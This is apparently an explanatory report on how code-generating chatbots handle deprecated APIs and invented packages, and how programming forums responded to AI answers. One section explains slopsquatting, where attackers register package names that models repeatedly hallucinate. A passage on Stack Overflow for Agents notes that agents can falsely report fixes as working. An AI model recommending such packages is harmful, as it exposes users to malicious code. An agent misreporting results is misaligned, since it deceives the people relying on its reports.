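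They cut off each function just before the line with the call and had a model write the next line. One function, for example, solved a system of equations with `torch.linalg.lstsq`, which replaced `torch.lstsq` in PyTorch 1.9. They then checked whether the model wrote the deprecated call, the replacement or something else. Most completions used neither call, since there are often several reasonable ways to continue a function. The last column below is calculated from the others.

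| Model | Used either call | Deprecated, in functions that used the old call | Deprecated, in functions that used the new call | Deprecated, overall | Deprecated, as a share of all completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350m | 11.0% | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% | 2.7% |
| CodeGen-2b | 18.8% | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| CodeGen-6b | 22.7% | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-1.3b | 11.0% | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 3.0% |
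| StarCoder2-3b | 9.3% | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% | 3.2% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 23.4% | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2% | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% | 4.9% |

GPT-3.5's 37.4% is a share of the few completions that used either the deprecated call or its replacement. Only about 5% of all its completions contained the deprecated call. Later papers repeat the 37.4% figure without mentioning that it excludes completions with neither call. For instance, *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API predictions are deprecated.

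The code above the missing line strongly affected which call the models chose. GPT-3.5 chose the deprecated call 86% of the time when the original function had used it, but only 18% when the function had used the replacement. Code written for an old library version contains other signs of its age, and the models continued in the same style. Someone who pastes an old script into a chatbot and asks for an addition is therefore likely to get deprecated calls in the reply.

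The overall rate also depends on the mix of functions. About a third of them used a deprecated call, and if half had, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49%. The models' rates were roughly 50 to 70% for PyTorch, which 40% of the functions came from, and about 20% or less for NumPy and scikit-learn.

Some of the deprecated calls may have been correct for the project. A project that runs PyTorch 1.8 needs `torch.lstsq`, because `torch.linalg.lstsq` does not exist in that version. Wang and colleagues did not check the completions against the version each project used, so they measured how often models generate the old call instead of its replacement, not how often the code fails.

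### Substituting the new call

The simplest remedy is to correct the model's code while the model is writing it. Wang and colleagues' ReplaceAPI method compares the model's line with a list of deprecated calls. If it finds one, it deletes the call and everything after it, inserts the name of the replacement, and has the model continue.

With six open models, the finished line contained the replacement in 85 to 99.6% of the cases tested. It exactly matched the original programmer's line in only 31 to 48%, though a line can differ from the original and still be correct. Some failures produced new invalid code. For example, after the program inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, one model continued with `_meta_graph_def(...)`, which turned a real TensorFlow function into a nonexistent one.

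A correct name can also give a wrong result. `torch.lstsq` takes the right-hand side of the equations first, and `torch.linalg.lstsq` takes it second:

```python
torch.lstsq(rhs, matrix)           # old call
torch.linalg.lstsq(rhs, matrix)    # runs, but solves the wrong equation
torch.linalg.lstsq(matrix, rhs)    # correct
```

For the equation 2x = 6, the correct line of code returns 3, and the wrong one returns 1/3 without an error message. The difference between the calls is easy to miss, as Wang and colleagues did when they cited this pair as an example of a move that left the arguments unchanged.

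A person using a chat window cannot apply ReplaceAPI but can name the new call in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a code comment that named the deprecated call and its replacement. GPT-3.5 used the replacement in 97% of cases, but the smallest CodeGen model did so in only 26%. GPT-3.5's whole line matched the original in 20.5% of cases, so the correct call name did not always come with correct arguments. Both methods also require someone to keep the list of replacements up to date.

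### Replacements that need more than a new name

Mahmud, Che and Yang (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates*, examined 1,000 deprecated Android methods and fields. About half of the replacements kept the same types and any arguments, so developers usually only had to change the name or location. The others took different arguments, returned a different type of value, or turned a field into a method. These shares are approximate because the study's categories for replacements that need several calls are slightly too small for the number of cases it counted. Python seems easier in this respect, since He and Xiao found that most Python replacements kept the same parameters.

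Android's `getAllNetworkInfo()` shows what an update can involve. This code uses it to check whether a phone is connected to any network:

```java
for (NetworkInfo info : manager.getAllNetworkInfo()) {
    if (info.isConnected()) return true;
}
return false;
```

The deprecation notice recommends `getAllNetworks()`. If a chatbot changes only the name, the code no longer compiles, because the new method returns `Network` objects instead of `NetworkInfo` objects. The program needs a second call to get the information for each network:

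```java
for (Network network : manager.getAllNetworks()) {
    NetworkInfo info = manager.getNetworkInfo(network);
    if (info != null && info.isConnected()) return true;
}
return false;
```

The check for `null` is necessary because a network can disappear between the two calls. `getAllNetworks()` arrived with Android 5.0, so an app that supports older phones also has to check the version and keep the old loop for them. The new method covers only networks Android is currently tracking, so a program that lists every network type, connected or not, would need further changes. Android's developers have since deprecated both new methods, so a chatbot that follows the original notice replaces one deprecated call with two.

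Mahmud and colleagues gave an unnamed language model 156 update tasks. Types and arguments stayed the same in only 25 of them. The prompt included the old code and the name of the replacement, and the model updated 139 correctly (89%). When the researchers added a short code pattern showing how programmers usually make that kind of change, the number rose to 147 (94%). They ran each prompt once and judged the results by reading the code, so part of the gain could be chance. The pattern did not help when a field had become a method or the reverse, and correct updates of this kind fell from 19 to 18 out of 23. Programmers handle those changes in more varied ways, and the supplied pattern fitted only 76% of the real examples.

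### Editing and unlearning

Developers who control a model can also try model editing, which adjusts a small part of the model so that it gives a new answer to a particular prompt. Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on three small open models, using only prompts that the unedited model had answered with a deprecated call in all three attempts.

AdaLoRA, a method that trains small additions to the model's layers, was the best at getting models to use the new call. The edited models produced the replacement for 98 to 99% of the prompts used for editing and for 58 to 74% of other functions that needed the same replacement. But on prompts unrelated to the edited call, they produced the same call as before only 49 to 55% of the time.

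Lin and colleagues reduced this damage with AdaLoRA-L, which edits only the layers that matter most for the call in question. It kept the same call in 80 to 88% of unrelated answers. They also report that it wrote complete, correct lines more often than ReplaceAPI on the prompts used in the edits and reworded copies of them. On other functions, ReplaceAPI matched the original line slightly more often for all three models, but it took about twice as long because the model had to write twice.

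Editing teaches a model one particular replacement, while unlearning makes the deprecated call less likely and leaves open what the model writes instead. Unlearning therefore suits cases where several other calls would work. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared eight unlearning methods with AdaLoRA-L in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model from Alibaba. The first two columns cover functions that the researchers kept out of the training, and HumanEval is a set of short Python exercises with automatic tests.

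| Method | Deprecated call | Replacement | Same call in unrelated answers | HumanEval solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 33.9% | 20.0% | | 51.8% |
| Gradient Difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 12.9% | 28.1% | 91.6% | 53.0% |
| Training on random labels | 0.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.7% | 86.2% | 43.0% | 4.3% |

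Training on random labels removed nearly all the deprecated calls, but the model could hardly write working code afterwards. Gradient Difference gave the best balance. It trains the model away from lines with the deprecated call and towards other lines it had written for the same prompts. It was less precise on another model, DeepSeek-Coder, where only 76% of unrelated answers kept the same call. Liu and colleagues also found that calls deprecated after a model's training data ended were harder to remove, and these are the calls on which the model is most likely to be out of date.

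The two papers report very different results for AdaLoRA-L. Lin and colleagues found that it barely changed HumanEval scores, while Liu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that scores fell by 90% on average. Liu and colleagues probably applied many edits to one model, while Lin and colleagues tested each edit separately. The setups also differed in other ways, since the starting scores reported for DeepSeek-Coder were 29.9% and 57.3%. A library upgrade usually changes many calls, so Liu and colleagues' result is the more relevant warning.

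Editing and unlearning can both make a model less useful to people who still need the old call, such as developers who use `torch.lstsq` in a project on PyTorch 1.8. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, notes that most such techniques have been tested only on models that newer ones have since replaced.

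### Version numbers and documentation

A user can tell a chatbot which version of a library is installed, or paste in its documentation. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested both kinds of help with 13 models and 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, identify functions from descriptions and list functions' arguments from memory. These are average scores out of 100:

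| Model | Calls that stayed the same | Calls that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The models did worst on changed calls in the most recent versions. They almost never chose a function that existed only in a different version, and more often chose the wrong function from the right version or invented one. They confused versions mostly in the arguments.

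Adding the version number to the prompt did not improve models' choice of function, and Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore versions. But unchanged calls outnumbered changed ones by about five to one in that task, and models rarely chose a function from the wrong version anyway, so there were few mistakes for the version number to correct.

Giving the model a description of the missing function, with its name removed, raised scores by 10 to 20 points. This is limited evidence that documentation helps, because the description also indicated what the programmer wanted to do. More direct evidence comes from an earlier benchmark, LibEvolutionEval, which showed that documentation for the right version can help, according to *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026).

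Unlike Cipollone and colleagues, Rasyidi and Faiz ran the code they collected. In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026), they gave 17 models 50 tasks using Qiskit, IBM's library for programming quantum computers. They asked for code for version 0.43, 1.3 or 2.0 and ran every program on all three. A program passed only if it ran without an error or a deprecation warning. The first three columns give the share that passed on the requested version. The last two use all 1,350 runs per model, including those on the other versions.

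| Model | Passed on 0.43 | Passed on 1.3 | Passed on 2.0 | Deprecation warning | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.0% | 43.3% | 85.3% | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.3% | 26.7% | 70.0% | 20% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 21.3% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.7% | 51.3% | 63.3% | 11% | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | 56.7% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 7% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35.3% | 4.0% | 12.7% | 7% | 76% |

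More than half of Claude Opus 4.7's failures were only warnings, while most of Llama 3.3's came from importing names that the installed library version did not have. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before versions 1.3 and 2.0 were released, so it could not have covered them.

The low scores on Qiskit 1.3 may exaggerate the models' mistakes. When GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the programs it wrote for 1.3 passed 25% of the time on 1.3 but 69% on 2.0. Programs that relied on calls due for removal would have failed on 2.0. Many of the programs that failed on 1.3 must therefore have used features that 1.3 lacks or triggered warnings inside Qiskit itself.

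Rasyidi and Faiz also tested whether models could repair programs that worked on the requested version but not on a newer one. They gave the model the error, the code and notes on what had changed. The reported rates imply that Claude Opus 4.7 fixed all 14 of its programs for version 2.0 but only 6 of 51 for version 1.3, while GPT-5.4 fixed all 26 for version 2.0 but only 1 of 71 for version 1.3. The researchers did not try repairs without the notes, so the error messages alone may account for some of the successes.

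The notes may also have been part of the problem. The paper lists Qiskit's `execute` function among those removed in 2.0, but the maintainers had already removed it in 1.0. A program for version 1.3 therefore needs the second of these lines:

```python
job = execute(circuit, backend)                   # removed in 1.0
job = backend.run(transpile(circuit, backend))    # works in 1.3 and 2.0
```

If the notes contained the same mistake, a model that followed them could have left the faulty line in place.

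*LibEvoBench* and the Qiskit test don't repeat Wang and colleagues' measurement, so they give no current figure to compare with the 37.4%. The rate has probably fallen for the best models, since successive GPT models in *LibEvoBench* invented fewer functions and chose the wrong one less often. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) offers a rough comparison from tasks where a deprecated call would also work. The best of its specially adapted models solved 26.8% of these tasks with current calls and another 4.9% with deprecated ones, so about 15% of its working solutions used a deprecated call.

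Coding agents will usually notice a removed call when they run the code, but a deprecated call may run without any visible warning. Python programmers can detect deprecated calls by running a script with the option `-W error::DeprecationWarning`, which turns deprecation warnings into errors. The option can also stop correct code when a warning comes from inside a library.

### Packages that do not exist

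Chatbots also invent whole packages. Programmers usually install Python packages from a public registry called PyPI and JavaScript packages from one called npm. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in the two languages and checked the packages named in them against the registries' lists. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The true rates could be higher, because an invented name that someone had already registered would have counted as real.

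An invented package normally does little harm, because the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name and publish malicious code under it, and the next person who follows the chatbot's advice installs that code without seeing an error. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It is practical because models often produce the same invented names again. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times, and 43% of the names appeared in every run. An attacker can therefore find useful names by asking a chatbot ordinary programming questions.

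Chatbots had recommended installing `huggingface-cli`, which is the name of a real command but was not the name of a package. In late 2023, security researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under that name on PyPI as a test and reported more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those downloads may not have come from chatbot recommendations, since a project from the Chinese company Alibaba also had the wrong name in its installation instructions.

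Newer results are hard to compare with the 5.2% figure. The prompts in *Refusing the Impossible* named the nonexistent package, so the test measured whether models correct a false assumption, not how often they invent packages. The decline in invented functions across GPT models suggests that the newer models may also invent fewer packages, but *LibEvoBench* did not test this.

Running the code is not a safe way to check an unfamiliar package. If an attacker has registered the package's name, the installation succeeds, and a coding agent that installs packages automatically may continue. Before installing the package, a respondent or user can look up who published it and when, and whether the official documentation of the tool it supposedly belongs to uses the same name.

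## Forum rules on AI answers and the gaps in the forum record

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT-written answers on December 5, 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. Some other forums allow AI text if the poster says where it came from. These rules protect readers from bad code, but when moderators delete answers, they also remove evidence of that code.

### Stack Overflow's ban

The moderators' first reason for the ban was that ChatGPT's average rate of correct answers was too low, according to a statement quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. They added that the wrong answers typically looked good and were very easy to produce, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT banned on Q&A site over ‘substantially harmful’ answers* (2022). People were posting thousands of these answers. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SOGPTSpotter* that many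 of these people could not check the answers themselves, and that the volunteers who could were soon overloaded.

Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asked how to undo the latest commit in Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to their code. ChatGPT recommended this command:

```text
git delete commit
```

Git has no `delete` command, so it rejects the line. The following command does what ChatGPT had promised, which was to remove the last commit and keep the changed files:

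```text
git reset --soft HEAD~1
```

Anyone with Git installed can find this error in seconds. Volunteers take much longer to find wrong explanations and faulty logic, which were more common in the answers that Kabir and colleagues graded.

Stack Overflow called the ban temporary, but Ma and colleagues still described it as the site's rule in February 2026. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* summarises a later help article, which adds that users expect answers from humans, that AI tools cannot reliably cite sources, and that anyone who wanted an AI answer could easily have got one elsewhere. Current models answer well-known questions far better than GPT-3.5 did, so accuracy is a weaker argument for the ban than it was in 2022. But most programmers now use a chatbot, which strengthens the argument that they can ask one themselves.

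It is unclear whether the ban reduced the amount of invalid code on the site. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with Reddit and found that Stack Overflow users wrote their answers differently after the ban. But the study measured language and votes, not whether the code ran.

### Rules on other forums

In January 2023, Home Assistant banned the use of ChatGPT and other AI systems to help people on its forum. Home Assistant's *Want to help others?* argues that AI answers are often wrong in ways that only an expert would notice, and that an expert would not need AI to write the answer. It also points out that when an answer doesn't work, people who try it tend to think they are doing something wrong.

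Under Home Assistant's rule, moderators ban anyone who posts an AI answer without saying so. If the person does say so, moderators delete the post and issue a warning. Users also may not tell each other to "ask ChatGPT". Home Assistant promised to revisit the rule if AI improved. The forum seems to have become more tolerant since then, as members were openly recommending models and prompts by 2025. The rule covered only people giving help, so users could still ask about code a chatbot had written.

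The company behind Stack Overflow also runs hundreds of other question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network. In early 2024, Stack Exchange announced that its code of conduct already prohibited unattributed AI text on every site. Each site's users can agree on a complete ban. On sites without one, people who start writing an answer see a banner with a reminder to cite AI tools.

Stack Exchange had first tried a banner about the AI policy on Stack Overflow. The banner reduced the number of posts flagged by users as AI-generated but had no significant effect on the number of answers written. Fewer people may have posted AI answers, or some may have disguised them better, since a flag shows only that a user suspected AI use.

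According to DevClass, Stack Exchange tested another approach on three smaller sites, including one for the Raspberry Pi. An AI system drafted answers, and the site kept each draft hidden until users with a reputation score of at least 50 had checked and approved it. Approved answers appeared under the name of an answer bot. This keeps unchecked answers from being published, but users still have to check them, and volunteers were already short of time for that in 2022.

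### Objections to bans

In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a discussion on the Python language's official forum, most participants wanted a ban, but several doubted that anyone could enforce it. One participant had no objection to people who ask an AI system, judge its output and rewrite it in their own words. Another pointed out that fewer than a dozen people had taken part, too few for a consensus.

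False accusations were a more immediate problem. In an earlier thread, participants had suspected ChatGPT of writing some strange code. An OpenAI employee was certain it hadn't, and thought the code had probably come from an accident with a code editor. The employee supported a ban on AI answers but asked people to be careful about accusing anyone, because confused beginners have always written bizarre code. Another participant admitted they had just wrongly accused someone on Stack Overflow. Someone suggested asking politely whether the person had written the code or copied it from somewhere.

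A draft policy in the same discussion would have required people to name the source of any text they had not written and to check its basic accuracy. It would also have covered plagiarism from humans, and it would not have penalized people for being honest. Under Home Assistant's rule, a person who discloses AI use gets a warning, while one who hides it successfully gets no penalty.

In 2023, Stack Overflow's owners barred moderators across the network from acting on a post merely because it seemed AI-generated, even if a detection tool had flagged it. *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a notice on the network's site for system administrators, summarises the change. Moderators could still remove a bad AI answer on the same grounds as any other bad answer.

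The company's decision infuriated many moderators. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ban had received 5,249 more upvotes than downvotes, the highest score on the network's site for discussing its own rules. Moderators went on strike from June to August 2023, and 125 of them signed a letter saying that they would not close posts or handle flags. Although the paper describes the decision as a reversal of the ban, the ban on Stack Overflow remained, according to DevClass. The new limits made it much harder to enforce.

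Judging an answer only by its content works well for `git delete commit`, because a moderator can reject the command without knowing who wrote it. It works less well when someone posts 50 plausible answers in an afternoon, because an expert has to check each one. A ban on AI answers lets moderators avoid that work only if they can tell which answers came from a chatbot.

### Detecting AI-written answers

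Ma and colleagues built SOGPTSpotter to help moderators detect ChatGPT answers. The tool has GPT-4 Turbo answer the same question in the formal, thorough and wordy style typical of chatbots. A neural network then compares this reference answer with the suspicious one and scores their similarity. If the score is above 0.5, the tool labels the suspicious answer as ChatGPT's.

Ma and colleagues trained the network on 4,800 questions, each with a human answer, a ChatGPT answer and a reference answer. The network turns each answer into a list of numbers so that the distance between two answers can be calculated. Training penalized the network unless the human answer was at least 0.6 farther from the reference answer than the ChatGPT answer was. Comparing answers to the same question helps because two answers about Git will share many words whoever wrote them.

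In a test on 600 human answers and 600 ChatGPT answers, the tool classified 97.67% correctly. The paper's other figures imply that it missed 20 ChatGPT answers and wrongly flagged 8 human ones. GPTZero, a general detector of AI text, classified 80.25% correctly.

The test was easier than real moderation because all the ChatGPT answers came straight from the model, whereas people on a forum may edit an answer or mix it with their own writing. The tool was also less accurate with answers from other models. Its score, which reflects both missed and false detections, fell from 97.6 for ChatGPT to 91.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The tool also made errors on short answers and answers that were mostly code, which is a serious weakness on a programming forum, where the whole repair may be one line.

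Ma and colleagues then ran the tool on 50,000 Stack Overflow answers posted between ChatGPT's release and April 2024, and it flagged 146. If it had made errors on human answers as often as in the test, it would have wrongly flagged more than 600. It must therefore have behaved quite differently on real answers, and it may have missed far more AI answers than the test suggests. The low count does not show that AI answers were rare, especially since moderators had presumably deleted many before the researchers drew their sample.

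Ma and colleagues chose 50 of the 146 answers and proposed edits that replaced their text with a note saying it was AI-generated. Reviewers accepted 47 of the edits, and the site removed those answers. The three rejected edits were for two very short answers and one that was mostly code. The 94% acceptance rate shows that reviewers found the tool's results believable, but nobody knew who had written the answers, and the note may have influenced the reviewers.

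Readers in the 2023 experiments also made mistakes, even when they saw a human answer beside ChatGPT's. Neither people nor tools are accurate enough to justify penalizing an answer for its style alone. An invented function or a dead documentation link is a better reason to delete an answer, whoever wrote it.

### What forum threads leave out

People seldom post code that works. A programmer who gets an error can paste it back into the chatbot, and if the second version works, the forum has no record of the error or the repair.

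Deletion removes more of the evidence. The invented `SecretManager.getSecret` answer is known only because another user had copied it into a question. Good answers have disappeared as well. Scholtz and colleagues report that some contributors deleted or garbled their own posts in protest after Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024. Moderators reversed more edits than before, which suggests that they restored some of these posts.

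Askers may also not mention that a chatbot wrote their code. Some participants in the Python discussion wanted to make this disclosure compulsory, because polished code makes respondents think the asker is a skilled programmer and write answers that are too advanced. Others in that discussion mistook human code for a chatbot's. Researchers will therefore miss some chatbot code if they search for threads that mention ChatGPT, and will include some human code if they rely on style.

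For these reasons, the share of failures among posted snippets is a poor measure of how often a chatbot fails. This table uses invented numbers for two chatbots, one of which fails ten times as often as the other.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets written | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 20% |
| Failing snippets | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Failing snippets that users post | 100 (1 in 20) | 100 (1 in 200) |
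| Working snippets that users post | 10 (1 in 9,800) | 10 (1 in 8,000) |
| Failures among posted snippets | 91% | 91% |

The two chatbots look identical on the forum. Perhaps B's users post a smaller share of their failures because B is good at repairing its own code when given the error message.

Among posted snippets, the odds of failure equal the chatbot's overall odds of failure multiplied by how much likelier users are to post a failing snippet than a working one. For A, this is 2/98 × 490 = 10, and for B it is 20/80 × 40 = 10. A researcher would need to know this multiplier to work back to the chatbot's failure rate, and forums do not record it.

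Changes over time have the same problem. If the number of threads about a chatbot's invented functions falls by 90%, the chatbot may have improved, or people may have stopped asking on that forum.

### The fall in questions

People have largely stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives monthly counts from Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's data. New questions peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014 and had fallen to 1,304 by July 2026, a drop of more than 99%.

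| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.18 million |
| 2020 | 1.85 million |
| 2022 | 1.34 million |
| 2023 | 790,000 |
| 2024 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 110,000 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,000 |

By late October 2026, the count had fallen to 1,000 or fewer, according to the Russian report *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (CNews, 2026).

Other published counts differ slightly, probably because people ran their searches at different times, but the overall trend is the same. For January 2026, Huxiu gives 2,910 questions, and ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) gives 2,640. For December 2025, Huxiu gives 3,312, while Hermes (2026), in *The Ghost Town Graph*, an AI-written blog post, quotes 3,862 from a report published in early January. Data Explorer's standard table of posts leaves out deleted questions, so the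 count for a past month shrinks as moderators and users delete more of them, which would explain the December figures. Deletions can't explain why ITPro's January figure is lower than Huxiu's later one, but ITPro's may come from a search made before the month's data were complete.

Sources disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to about 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Around that time, Stack Overflow's moderators became quicker to close duplicate and unsuitable questions. Huxiu cites a 2022 study of 968 posts by new users, of which 49% were closed, got no reply or received an unexplained negative score. In ITPro's report, Behnam Bastani, who runs an AI company, blames years of "gatekeeping and moderator friction" for driving developers away and says AI sped up the decline. Vincent Schmalbach,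 a freelance developer, thinks AI alone killed the site. He agrees that people's questions got closed for no reason but says that they put up with it and kept using the site.

The yearly counts support Schmalbach. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 8% a year. At that pace, 2025 would have had about a million questions, nine times the actual number. The earlier decline accounts for only a small part of the collapse, and chatbots are the obvious explanation for the rest. Harsh moderation may have contributed by making people eager to leave once they had an alternative. Some of the earlier decline may be harmless, since people have less reason to ask new questions when millions have already been answered.

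### Departing experts

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland studied the people who answer questions on Stack Overflow. His working paper, released in July 2026, followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), those leaving were disproportionately the most skilled contributors with the highest reputations. Huxiu's more precise account says that users with high reputations began leaving faster in 2022, and that their departure rate gradually caught up with the rate for users with low reputations, which had always been higher. The experts' behaviour changed more, but they were not necessarily more likely to leave than other users.

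Ching attributes the change to what he calls signal compression. A good answer used to show that its author had spent years learning a subject. Now that anyone can post something similar from a chatbot, experts get less recognition for their effort and have less reason to contribute.

This is plausible, but the dates when people left don't show why they left. Experts also had fewer questions to answer, and many were angry with the company. Scholtz and colleagues also discuss the loss of contributors but explicitly make no claim about its cause.

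Daniel Gross recognized another database's rules in a Db2 query. Whatever the reason, fewer people like him are reading new questions, so more threads about invalid code will probably go unanswered.

On October 29, 2026, Stack Overflow responded to predictions of its demise. Its senior vice president of community argued that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of that knowledge, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The executive said developers now ask more advanced questions and visit the site to verify AI answers. They also use its content indirectly, because AI companies train their models on it. Chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar had earlier made a similar argument to ITPro, citing the company's product for businesses and its data deals with Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

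The reply does not dispute the monthly counts, and it is right that old answers remain useful. But answers also go out of date, like those that use pandas' `append`, and someone has to notice and post the replacement. With only about 1,000 new questions a month across all programming languages, the site will contain little about libraries that changed in 2026, and other developers can't see the solutions people find in private chats.

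### Stack Overflow for Agents

In June 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a database meant to keep some of this knowledge. Coding agents search it and add to it through an API, so if one agent finds out how to deal with a changed library, others can look up the fix instead of working it out again. Mozilla has a similar open-source project called cq, according to InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026).

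An agent is supposed to search the database before attempting something unfamiliar. If it finds nothing and then solves the problem, it drafts a post. The service accepts three kinds: unsolved questions, accounts of how an agent found and fixed a fault, and reusable designs.

InfoQ writes that someone must review and approve each post before publication, but the company's own description is weaker. The service's instruction file tells the agent to show the draft to its owner, which is a safeguard only if the agent obeys and the owner reads the draft. Each agent is linked to its owner's Stack Overflow account, so bad posts can damage the owner's reputation.

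Most of the checking happens after publication. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (2026), a developer's blog post, explains that after trying a fix, an agent reports whether the fix worked as written, worked with changes or failed. These reports count for more than votes, and agents earn reputation by making them. The developer points out that an agent can wrongly report success and a company gets a more reliable signal by running its own tests.

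An accurate report can also support a bad repair. Suppose an agent runs into the missing `append` method in pandas and posts `_append` as the fix, as Python's error message suggests. Other agents run it without errors and truthfully report that it worked as written. But `_append` is an internal method that may change without notice, and the agents' reports would not mention this unless one of them had checked more than whether the code ran.

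The launch post gives no figures on how many posts were wrong. Stack Overflow's users received the service badly. When the blog post appeared, the announcement had a score of minus 48, and all 12 replies were critical. One pointed out that the site's terms of service prohibited AI agents from using it. Others objected that the new content lacks the open licence that lets anyone reuse ordinary Stack Overflow answers.

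The service could still fill one gap in the forum record, because agents are supposed to report successes as well as failures. Researchers could calculate how often a particular fix works and with which versions of a library, but not how often agents write invalid code, since an agent that succeeds on its first attempt has nothing to post.
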